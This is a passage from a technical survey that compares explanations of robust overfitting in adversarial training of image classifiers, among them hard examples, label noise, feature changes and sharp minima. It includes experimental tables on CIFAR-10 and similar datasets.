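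Removing the images that the network classified confidently only after the cut reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.42 points. Removing the images it had already classified confidently before the cut increased the gap to 5.57 points. These differences are small, but they agree with Yu and colleagues' finding that the newly fitted images cause the overfitting.

### The same remedies under AutoAttack

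Much of the evidence that low-loss images cause robust overfitting comes from tests with PGD, and the results differ under AutoAttack. The table compares four changes to PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracies are in percent. The PGD attack uses 20 steps, except for Co-teaching, where it uses ten.

| Change to training | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
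|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Low losses scaled up | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Low losses raised by changing the weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| Low-loss images removed | 55.48 | 52.52 | 42.87 | 32.90 |
| Co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 49.60 | 48.49 |

The results for the unmodified network and the two methods that raise low losses come from Yu and colleagues. Those for the removal come from Lin and colleagues, and those for Co-teaching come from Dong and colleagues. Lin's and Dong's unmodified networks were within a percentage point of Yu's in every column.

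Yu and colleagues scale any loss below 1.5 up to 1.5, which makes the network take larger steps on images it has begun to fit. Under PGD this seems to cure robust overfitting completely, but accuracy under AutoAttack drops by almost 20 points at the best checkpoint. This drop makes the level PGD curve poor evidence for the cause of robust overfitting, though Yu and colleagues say the drop doesn't matter because they designed the method only to verify that cause.

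Lin and colleagues' removal of low-loss images has the same problem. It reduced robust overfitting under PGD-20 but worsened it under AutoAttack, where the best-to-final drop grew from 5.3 points to 10.0. They suggest that the removed images contained useful information. Their cutoff was also very broad, since they removed images with a clean loss below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability above 22% for the correct class. The experiment therefore tests removing most well-fitted images, not just memorized ones. Yu and colleagues' removal curves call for the same caution if they also come from PGD.

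Their other method, which temporarily changes the weights to increase the loss on low-loss images, does still work under AutoAttack. It shrank the drop from 5.9 points to 0.4 and raised best accuracy by 2.7 points. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) shows that this method keeps the network from fitting its training images closely. At epoch 200, the network gave the correct class of its training images an average probability of only about 0.4, and only 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5. Adding temporal ensembling, which discourages predictions from moving far from their past average, did not improve robust accuracy further. The two remedies may therefore work in the same way, by stopping the network from becoming too confident on its training images. But changing the weights also favors flatter regions of the weight loss landscape, so the method's success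 does not establish that low-loss images are the cause.

Results with Co-teaching support the idea that memorizing hard images causes robust overfitting. Two networks train together, and each selects low-loss images for the other to train on, so both mostly avoid high-loss images. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.1 points, compared with 5.9 for Dong and colleagues' unmodified network, and best accuracy was 1.9 points higher. Yu and colleagues found no such benefit from removing high-loss images, perhaps because they removed them only once, whereas Co-teaching repeats the selection throughout training. Training two networks that correct each other may also help, apart from any effect of avoiding hard images.

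Removing images by their loss cannot explain why memorizing one image should make predictions on others less robust. This is harder to explain because extra network width helps, even though a wider network can memorize more easily. Dong and colleagues attribute the harm to one-hot labels, which train the network to be fully confident even about images so close to another class that it should not be fully confident about them after an attack.

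## Wrong labels as the cause

A training label can be wrong in two ways. The dataset may contain a mistake, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Or the label may be right for the original image but inaccurate for the altered image the network trains on. Researchers call both "label noise", but they are separate explanations for robust overfitting, and the evidence for each is different.

### Mislabeled training images

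Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting even a few mislabeled examples can make a classifier vulnerable to attack. Suppose that K small balls of radius ρ together hold a share c₁ of the data, that each holds at least c₂/K, and that each contains only one class. Every training label is then flipped with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

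(K / (η · c₂)) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate of at least c₁ under an attack of size 2ρ.

This holds because, with that many examples, every ball probably contains a mislabeled one. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabeled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. If 100 balls each hold 1% of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable with 95% probability.

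Fitting wrong labels can reduce robustness even while clean accuracy stays high. Sanyal and colleagues built a toy dataset by adding random noise to copies of two MNIST digits, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels and used ordinary training until the network fit all of them. Over a range of flip rates, clean accuracy stayed near 100% while accuracy under PGD attacks fell sharply. In a pattern that resembles robust overfitting, the network fit the correct labels by iteration 20 and the wrong ones only by iteration 160, when many more attacks succeeded.

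Adversarial training is less prone than ordinary training to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues looked through the CIFAR-10 images that adversarially trained networks misclassified and found several that were mislabeled, all of which ordinary training had fit. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, which is 9,000 of its 60,000 training images. An adversarially trained network then misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, so the network evidently memorized nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

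Wrong labels probably don't do much damage on CIFAR-10 in the way the theorem describes. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is three to seven times the usual attack radius in standard datasets, with a handful of exceptions. Those training images include mislabeled ones, so an attacker can't move a typical test image onto a mislabeled image, or even into the region around it that adversarial training fits.

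Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, acknowledge a similar gap. They proved a version of the theorem that doesn't need single-class balls, but they roughly estimate that it would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples to explain an effect seen on MNIST with 50,000. They also proved that no theorem covering all classifiers and data can do much better, because some classifiers fit a great many wrong labels and remain robust. The harm in experiments must therefore depend on how networks fit wrong labels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyzes models in which fitting noise greatly increases the error under attack, even though the true function is robust.

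Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labeling mistakes hurt robustness less than random label flips at the same rate. CIFAR-10 contains the same mistakes whatever the perturbation budget, so they don't easily explain why robust overfitting nearly disappears at small budgets.

### Correct labels that an attack makes inaccurate

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that the attack creates label noise even if every original label is correct. They treat the true label of an input x as a probability distribution over the classes, P(Y|x). The attack changes x to x′, which has a different label distribution, but adversarial training gives x′ the label of x.

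Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions centered at +1 and −1, each with variance 1. A point at x belongs to the positive class with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.73 at x = 0.5. An attack with a budget of 0.4 moves a positive example from 0.5 to 0.1, where that probability is 0.55, but the one-hot label still gives the positive class a probability of 1.

Dong, Liu and Shang define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true label, which is drawn at random from P(Y|x). They define data quality, q, as the average probability of the assigned label before the attack. Apart from sampling error, label noise is at least the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the assigned and true distributions. They use the distribution before the attack as the assigned one,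 so the distance in the example is 0.73 − 0.55 = 0.18. If an attack moves 10% of the probability away from the labeled class on every image, about 10% of the labels are wrong in this sense, even though the labeled class remains by far the most likely.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound for a training set of N attacked examples. With probability at least 1 − δ:

label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σₘ/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

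Here L is the fastest rate at which the probability of the labeled class can change with the input, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the training inputs.

The first term comes from the gradient of the labeled class's probability. A small attack lowers that probability by about ε times the length of the gradient. The gradient is zero where the probability peaks at 1, and it grows with distance from the peak. An ambiguous image must be some distance from the peak, because the probability can't change at a rate above L. The attack therefore shifts the labels of ambiguous images most. Dong, Liu and Shang derive from this that label noise grows with the attack budget and shrinks as data quality improves. Robust overfitting follows the same pattern over the usual range of budgets.

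The theorem supports the direction of these effects better than their size. A lower bound that rises with ε doesn't prove that the noise rises in proportion. For the point at 0.5 in the example, the bound on the distance is slightly below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also requires the probability to curve in every direction, but many changes to an image don't affect its class.

The attack also depends on the label, which the argument does not account for. In the example, it moves positive examples down by 0.4 and negative ones up by 0.4, so the altered points at 0.1 come from both classes. About 53% of them have a positive label, close to the true 55%. The mismatch is larger at 0.5, where 65% of the altered points have a positive label and the true figure is 73%, but it never exceeds about 11 percentage points. The attack does create label noise here, but less than one would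 expect from the 0.18.

### Experiments on label mismatch

To isolate the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training, Dong, Liu and Shang altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by attacking a network that was already robust, and kept the original labels. They then trained a WRN-28-5 on the altered images for 1,000 epochs, using ordinary training. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test accuracy peaked and then clearly fell. It didn't fall when they trained on unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at a strength of 80/255.

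So altering the images is not enough to cause overfitting, and it matters that the changes push them toward other classes. This is expected if wrong labels are the cause. But such changes also add misleading patterns to the images, and a network may overfit to those patterns whether or not the true labels have changed.

Their test of data quality has a similar problem. They ranked training images by the average probability that ten adversarially trained networks assigned to the labeled class, and found that robust overfitting was milder when they trained on the top-ranked images. This ranking also selects easy images, so the explanation based on hard examples predicts the same result.

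Dong, Liu and Shang also trained a WRN-28-5 for much longer than usual at a constant learning rate of 0.1. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 rose, fell, and then rose again after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, a second rise like this often requires many wrong labels, so they take it as a further sign of label noise. The fall seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy stays level at this learning rate. The results may differ because Dong, Liu and Shang used no weight decay.

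If wrong labels cause the decline, correcting them should reduce it. Replacing the copied labels with adjusted predictions from another robust network shrank a ResNet-18's drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.3, although these soft labels may also help for other reasons.

### Whether small changes alter the true label

People can sometimes see perturbations of size 8/255, so these may change what an image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network with 73.7% robust accuracy and showed the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified to three people and GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39%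 of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

Some of these images were hard to begin with, but the people were about 25% less accurate on the altered versions than on the originals. The weaker attack used in training can have the same effect. After ten PGD steps, one picture of a horse looked like either a dog or a horse.

All three people belonged to the research team, so the 7.3% figure is rough. It probably also overstates the problem for the networks in most studies of robust overfitting, which are much less robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes designed to fool ordinary networks had little effect on what people reported seeing, but those designed to fool robust networks often changed it. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. That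 budget is large, allowing an average change of about 20 levels per value if the images were 224 by 224 pixels.

The wide separation between classes means that an attack can't turn one real image into another of a different class, but it could still change an image's true label. The picture that looked like either a dog or a horse lies in the space between classes, where the dataset has no images and distances give no information about the right label.

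For most images, the attack may change only the network's estimate of the label. Dong, Liu and Shang's second theorem covers this case, but it assumes that an adversarially trained network's predictions are close to the true distribution. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. It compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted individual choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the majority answer of the other participants was at least 85% accurate. On images designed to make other networks disagree, the classifiers beat chance but still did worse than the human majority. ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, but a network's drop in confidence under attack is still weak evidence that the true label has changed.

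### Whether it matters that a label is correct

Lee and colleagues found that random labels did serious damage when assigned to easy images but barely reduced robust accuracy when assigned to the hardest ones. Correct labels therefore matter for easy images, though perhaps not for hard ones.

Sanyal and colleagues similarly found that their adversarially trained networks failed to fit both mislabeled images and rare but correctly labeled ones, and then misclassified test images similar to the rare ones that ordinary networks got right. A correct label on a hard image seems to matter mostly for clean accuracy. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize existing theories for treating valid but unusual examples the same as mislabeled ones.

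A more recent test also suggests that most of the hard images have correct labels. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 and 60 WRN-34-10 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They then looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a design got wrong at their most robust checkpoints, and found 5,217 for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for WRN-34-10. They conclude that the cause is the smaller network's limited capacity, not corrupted data. The larger network might instead have memorized more images before its robustness peaked, but it is unlikely that thousands of labels are wrong.

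They also prove, in a simplified two-layer model, that a correct label can do harm. Some training examples have a robust feature that the network can't represent. If the training target for these examples is confident, the network fits it by memorizing random noise in each one, and the memorized noise eventually overpowers the robust feature learned from the other examples. If the target is uncertain, the network memorizes much less. The harm comes from training the network to be more confident than the robust features it can represent would justify.

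Adding wrong labels can even reduce robust overfitting. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) flipped a random selection of labels at the start of every epoch. It began with 5% of labels and raised the share, up to 60%, whenever robust validation accuracy fell. The drop in a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack shrank from 4.8 points to 0.8, and its best robust accuracy rose slightly, from 48.1% to 48.7%. This is evidence against wrong labels being harmful in themselves. Because the flipped labels changed every epoch, the network had no fixed set of mistakes to memorize.

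Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried spreading the same share of probability evenly over the other classes, on the same schedule. Averaged over many epochs, the labels are nearly the same as with random flips, yet the drop was still 3.5 points. So the accuracy of the average label can't be the whole explanation, and repeatedly showing the network the same target for an image also seems to matter.

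## Changes in the features the network uses late in training

Neither hard examples nor inaccurate labels, both faults in the training data, fully explains why fitting some images should make a network less robust on others. One possible reason is that the network begins to classify images by different patterns, though three accounts differ on which patterns those are. Another possible reason is the goal of the training attack.

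### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

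E[min { y · f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose two features each have an average agreement of 0.5 with the label, and an attack can lower the first feature's agreement by 0.2 and the second's by 0.8. The first still has an agreement of 0.3, so it is robust. The second falls to −0.3, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

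Non-robust features carry information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images had 63.3% clean accuracy on the original test set, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a harder version, the new label depended on the true class, so robust features were consistently associated with the wrong class, but clean accuracy was still 43.7%.

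Adversarial training should discourage a network from using non-robust features, because an attack can make them indicate the wrong label. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) confirms this by showing that adversarial training drops exactly the non-robust features on synthetic data where the type of every feature is known.

Some attacks don't rely on non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since they transfer poorly to networks that learn without labels. But Wang and colleagues point out that an account of robust overfitting only requires these features to be useful for classification.

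### Training as a game between attacker and trainer

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who raises the loss, and a trainer, who lowers it. At a high learning rate the two are in balance. The attacker adds non-robust features of other classes to the training images, and the trainer can't fit them, so the network classifies an image correctly only if the image's robust features are enough. A lower learning rate lets the trainer fit finer detail, which upsets the balance.

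One experiment gave later checkpoints the attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. When the learning rate stayed at 0.1, checkpoints from epoch 150 onward classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. When the learning rate was cut as usual, checkpoints after the cut classified most of them correctly.

To do this, the network has to learn associations that would make it easier to attack. If the attack adds non-robust dog features to a training photograph of a cat, and the network learns to answer "cat" anyway, it comes to treat those dog features as a sign of a cat. An attacker who wants the network to misclassify a test photograph of a dog can then add more of these dog features instead of cat features. The dog features should be easier to find when starting from a dog.

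This argument holds only if attacked training images contain features of the class the network mistakes them for. Wang and colleagues tested this by relabeling such images with the network's wrong answers and continuing to train on them without an attack. Clean test accuracy settled above 55%, whereas with random labels it fell to about 10%, so the wrong answers did correspond to real features.

They then tested four consequences of the account.

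*Stronger non-robust features should lower robust test accuracy more.* One experiment altered the training images by up to 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, then trained the network for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Larger alterations led to lower robust test accuracy, and the effect was much stronger with the learning-rate cut than without it. But changes that lower the loss add features of the correct class, so the experiment doesn't test the crucial step, in which the network links features of one class to the label of another, such as dog features to the label "cat".

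*Attacks on test images should need fewer features of the wrong class.* Test images were attacked using a late checkpoint, and those it misclassified were then given to the epoch-60 network. The share on which the epoch-60 network gave the same wrong answer fell as robust overfitting worsened, as predicted. It might also have fallen simply because the late network differs more from the epoch-60 network, so attacks transfer less well between them.

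*Errors should reverse direction.* If the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the learning rate was cut, it should mistake attacked test dogs for cats more often afterwards. Across all pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of error rose after the cut, but stayed near zero when the learning rate was not cut.

*The confusion matrix should become symmetric.* This matrix counts how many images of each class the network assigns to each other class. Wang and colleagues measured its asymmetry by the spectral norm of the difference between the matrix and its transpose. The norm is zero if the network mistakes dogs for cats as often as cats for dogs, and likewise for every other pair of classes. It fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 by about epoch 200.

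The last two results may have a simpler explanation. At a high learning rate the weights keep jumping, and at any one epoch the network may favor some classes, so that errors between two classes go mostly in one direction. Cutting the learning rate lets the weights settle and could remove these imbalances. The more cat-to-dog errors had dominated, for example, the more dog-to-cat errors would then rise, which would produce both the correlation and the symmetry. The matrix became symmetric immediately after the cut, when robust accuracy is near its peak, rather than gradually over the long decline. Wang and colleagues attribute the early imbalance to the dataset because the training and test matrices looked nearly the same, but a network that favors one class would do so on both sets.

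The same changes appeared when the measurements were repeated with cosine and linear learning-rate schedules, under which severe overfitting also occurs. Attacks contained fewer features of the wrong class, errors reversed direction, and the matrix became symmetric. These patterns therefore don't depend on a sudden cut in the learning rate, though the weights also settle under gradual schedules.

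### Rebalancing the game

If the trainer has become too strong, weakening it should help. Wang and colleagues call their remedy ReBAT. It makes a smaller learning-rate cut, by a factor of 1.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and adds a penalty to the loss on each attacked image x′:

L(f(x′; θ), y) + λ · KL(f(x′; θ) ‖ f(x′; φ))

Here φ is a running average of the weights θ, and the penalty keeps the network's predictions close to those of the averaged network. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ReBAT and PGD adversarial training. Tiny-ImageNet has 64-by-64 images in 200 classes.

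| Dataset and network | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | ReBAT, best | ReBAT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.94 | 45.87 | 54.78 | 54.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.84 | 19.80 | 27.60 | 27.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.29 | 14.19 | 20.54 | 19.79 |

The final checkpoint's figure can exceed the best checkpoint's because the best checkpoint was chosen by its accuracy under PGD-20 on validation images. ReBAT lowered the ResNet-18's final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.67% to 81.91% and increased the time per epoch by only about 3%.

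For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the small cut and the averaged weights. The penalty added only 0.3 points at the best checkpoint and 0.6 at the end. It matters more after a full tenfold cut, when it reduced the drop from 6.06 points to 1.58.

ReBAT works by limiting how closely the network fits the training images. At epoch 200, its robust accuracy on the training set was about 65%, compared with more than 80% for PGD training. Its success therefore supports any explanation in which late fitting causes robust overfitting, whether or not that fitting involves non-robust features.

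### Removing the perturbation but keeping the image

An attacked image consists of a clean image and a perturbation, and either could be responsible for the decline. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tried to separate them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way until epoch 100, then continued in three ways that differed only in how they treated images with a loss under attack below 1.5:

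- The first run kept training on the attacked images.
- The second left these images out entirely.
- The third kept the images but removed the perturbations.

Robust overfitting was much milder in the second run but severe in the first and third. The second and third runs differ only in whether the clean images remain, so Yu, Shi and colleagues conclude that the clean images cause robust overfitting. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with a WRN-34-10, and with TRADES.

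The comparison shows that low-loss images can lower robust accuracy without any perturbation, but the reason may differ from the one in normal adversarial training. The third run is partly ordinary training, which doesn't discourage the use of non-robust features, so we would expect it to lose robustness anyway. There is also no run with the perturbations alone, since a perturbation has to be added to an image.

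A related experiment strengthens this concern. Yu, Shi and colleagues kept the low-loss images but varied the attack budget on them, and tested every network at 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Budget on low-loss images | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.71 | 45.17 | 36.61 | 8.56 |
| 8/255 | 83.87 | 47.74 | 41.42 | 6.32 |
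| 16/255 | 76.84 | 49.11 | 46.24 | 2.87 |
| 24/255 | 72.71 | 46.86 | 44.63 | 2.23 |

Without perturbations, the final network was almost five points less robust than with the normal attack, so perturbations at the usual budget evidently prevent part of the decline. This is consistent with the view that the clean images contain harmful features, but we would also expect it if the unattacked images had undone some of the adversarial training.

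Dong, Liu and Shang's experiment suggests the opposite, because their network overfitted to attacked images but not to unaltered ones. However, they used ordinary training and measured clean accuracy, so the two results do not directly conflict.

Yu, Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to "non-effective features", which are robust on the training images but not on the test images. As training continues, the network's loss falls much further on the training set than on the test set, and more features become non-effective. Wang and colleagues give their falsely memorized features an almost identical formal definition. The two accounts differ mainly in whether the attack adds these features or the clean images already contain them.

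The idea of non-effective features is hard to test because it comes close to restating the robust generalization gap. Yu, Shi and colleagues do not identify such features directly, but use the share of low-loss images in each batch to estimate how far the network has advanced on the training set. When they limited this share with data augmentation, the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack shrank from 6.2 points with no limit to 1.9 with the strictest limit. Part of this improvement came from a lower peak, since best accuracy under AutoAttack also fell from 47.77% to 45.18%, although best accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.17% to 55.99%.

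### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues divide robust features differently, into those specific to one class and those shared by several, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. They argue that the network learns both kinds at first and later stops using the shared ones.

Learning to detect wheels lowers the loss early in training because it separates cars from frogs and birds. But wheels also raise a car's score for "truck". Once the loss is low, the probability still assigned to "truck" accounts for part of the remaining loss, because the one-hot label puts all the probability on "car". The network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels, but it then loses a robust way to tell cars from animals.

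To measure this, they looked at the last layer. A network computes n feature values g₁(x), …, gₙ(x) and multiplies them by weights to get a score for each class. The contribution of feature j to the score of class i is:

gⱼ(x) · W[i, j]

Averaging these contributions over the attacked test images of each class gives a list of n numbers per class. Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the cosine similarities between the lists of every two classes, with negative values counted as zero. Each pair counts twice, so CIFAR-10 has 90 terms. The table shows CAS for a ResNet-18 at three training budgets.

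| Training budget | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At 8/255, the average similarity per pair fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. The similarity hardly changed at 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, or when the network trained on soft labels from another network. At budgets above 8/255, the network learned fewer shared features, so it had fewer to lose, which could explain why robust accuracy drops less. CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 budget, and in a small vision transformer.

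Wei and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a score. They chose attacked images that the best checkpoint classified correctly but the last one misclassified. In one image of a car, the best checkpoint used most of the vehicle, including a wheel, while the last used only the roof. They acknowledge that many images give less clear results.

CAS tracks the decline closely within a run, but it does not reliably indicate robustness. At 8/255, the network had a CAS of 16.7 and 36.9% robust accuracy at epoch 10, but a CAS of 9.0 and 42.5% robust accuracy at the end of training. A fall in CAS may also be a side effect of fitting one-hot labels more closely, which pushes the classes apart regardless of which features the network uses. An experiment that kept the shared features while the network fitted its training images just as closely would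 distinguish this effect from a loss of shared features.

### What the theory of shared features proves

Wei and colleagues support their account with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. The classifier gives weight w₁ to each class's own feature and w₂ to its two shared features. Its loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, plus a penalty on large weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the average loss is:

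−(μ − 2ε) · w₁ − (μ − 2ε − σ/√π) · w₂ + (λ/2) · (w₁² + w₂²)

The loss is lowest at w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or at w₂ = 0 if that value is negative. The term σ/√π appears because the strongest wrong class is the one whose shared feature happens to be larger. Training therefore drops the shared features at a smaller perturbation budget ε than the class-specific ones. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it drops the shared features at ε = 0.36 and keeps the class-specific ones up to ε = 0.5.

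A second theorem is meant to show that the shared features were worth keeping. It proves that raising w₂ from 0 to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to beat any given wrong class under attack. In the example with ε = 0.4, this probability rises from 66% to 71%.

But the proof compares only two classes at a time, and a prediction is correct only if the true class scores higher than both wrong classes. The probability of that falls from 66% to about 57%. Once the budget is large enough that training drops the shared features, even a small weight on them lowers three-class accuracy. So in this model, the features that training drops would not have helped.

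The model also averages over the whole data distribution, so it has no separate training and test data and can't reproduce robust overfitting. Its third theorem is more useful, showing that label smoothing raises the perturbation budget at which training drops shared features, because smoothed labels reward giving the wrong classes some score.

### An attacker with a different objective

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attribute robust overfitting to the attack's objective. They argue that the network should minimize cross-entropy because a low loss guarantees few errors, but that the attacker should not maximize it, since a high loss does not guarantee an error.

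Suppose an attack on a ten-class network can reach one of two outcomes. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 11% and every other class slightly less, so the answer is right but the cross-entropy loss is 2.2. In the second, the correct class has 49% and one other class has 51%, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.7. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first outcome and fails to cause an error.

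Their attack, BETA, instead maximizes the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It does this for each wrong class and keeps the change to the image that gives the largest difference. If the search is exact, a positive difference means the attack succeeded, and a negative one means no successful attack exists. BETA-AT trains the network on these changed images with the usual cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10 it needs nine attacks per image, so it is much slower than PGD training.

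The table gives the results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. The number after each method is the number of attack steps in training. APGD is the version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training method | Clean, last | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.42 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
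| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 81.72 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA-AT barely declined under either attack, but the comparison with PGD training is less convincing. The PGD-trained network's best checkpoint had 46.74% accuracy under PGD-10, whereas Rice and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both got about 53% with a ResNet-18. Ten-step BETA-AT held steady at 45% under PGD-40, roughly where PGD-trained networks in other studies end up after their decline. It may have avoided a similar decline partly because it never reached their peak accuracy. The PGD-trained network's last checkpoint also did better under APGD than under PGD-40, although APGD is usually the stronger attack, and its accuracy under APGD was only 1.7 points below the best checkpoint's.

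Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong attack objective. But the objective is the same before and after robust test accuracy peaks, so it doesn't explain why overfitting starts when it does. A weak attack also doesn't explain why the network withstands PGD on its training images but not on new ones.

### Results that separate the accounts

All three feature-based accounts explain why robust overfitting rises and then falls as the attack budget grows, so this pattern does not favor any of them. Wang and colleagues argue that a very strong attack keeps the trainer from fitting non-robust features. Yu, Shi and colleagues argue that it keeps the network's performance on training and test images similar. Wei and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they measured lower similarity between classes at large budgets.

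Removing the perturbations from low-loss images is a better test. If the network overfits to features that the attack adds, this should make the decline milder. It didn't, which at face value counts against the game account. But training on clean images itself reduces robustness, so the result is hard to interpret.

The new errors might be more informative. A feature that cars and trucks share can't help the network tell them apart, so losing it should mainly cause confusion with other classes, such as cars with frogs. The game account predicts more errors between classes that the network already confused in training, but in the opposite direction. The reversed errors that Wang and colleagues found favor the game account here, unless they only reflect the weights settling. Most of the settling should be over soon after the learning-rate cut, so comparing the confusion matrix from that point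 with the one at the end of training would help to rule this out.

The important comparison between BETA-AT and PGD training is their robust accuracy on the training images. If BETA-AT fits these images as closely and its robust test accuracy still does not fall, the attack's objective itself matters. If BETA-AT fits them less closely, it probably works for the same reason as ReBAT.

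## Flat and sharp minima, and adversarial weight perturbation

Another explanation of robust overfitting is that training moves the weights into sharp regions of the weight loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. In flat regions, the same changes barely alter the loss. The weights do move into sharper regions as robust overfitting sets in, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to stay in flat regions, removes most of the decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is less certain that flatness itself causes the improvement.

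### What flatness measures

Let ρ(w) be the average loss on attacked images for a network with weights w, where the attack is always recomputed for the weights in question. Flatness is the rise in this loss when the weights move by a vector v of a set length:

ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)

A smaller rise in the loss means a flatter region. Averaging the rise over random directions of v gives average flatness, and taking the direction that raises the loss most gives worst-case flatness.

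With a single weight, the loss near a minimum is roughly a parabola. Moving the weight a distance s from the minimum raises the loss by about ½ · c · s², where c is the curvature. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100. A network with millions of weights has a curvature in every direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives all of these curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest of them.

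The usual argument for flat minima starts from the fact that test images give a slightly different loss surface from training images. Suppose the test minimum lies 0.1 away from the training minimum. A network at the training minimum then has a test loss 0.005 above the lowest possible value in the flat case and 0.5 above it in the sharp case.

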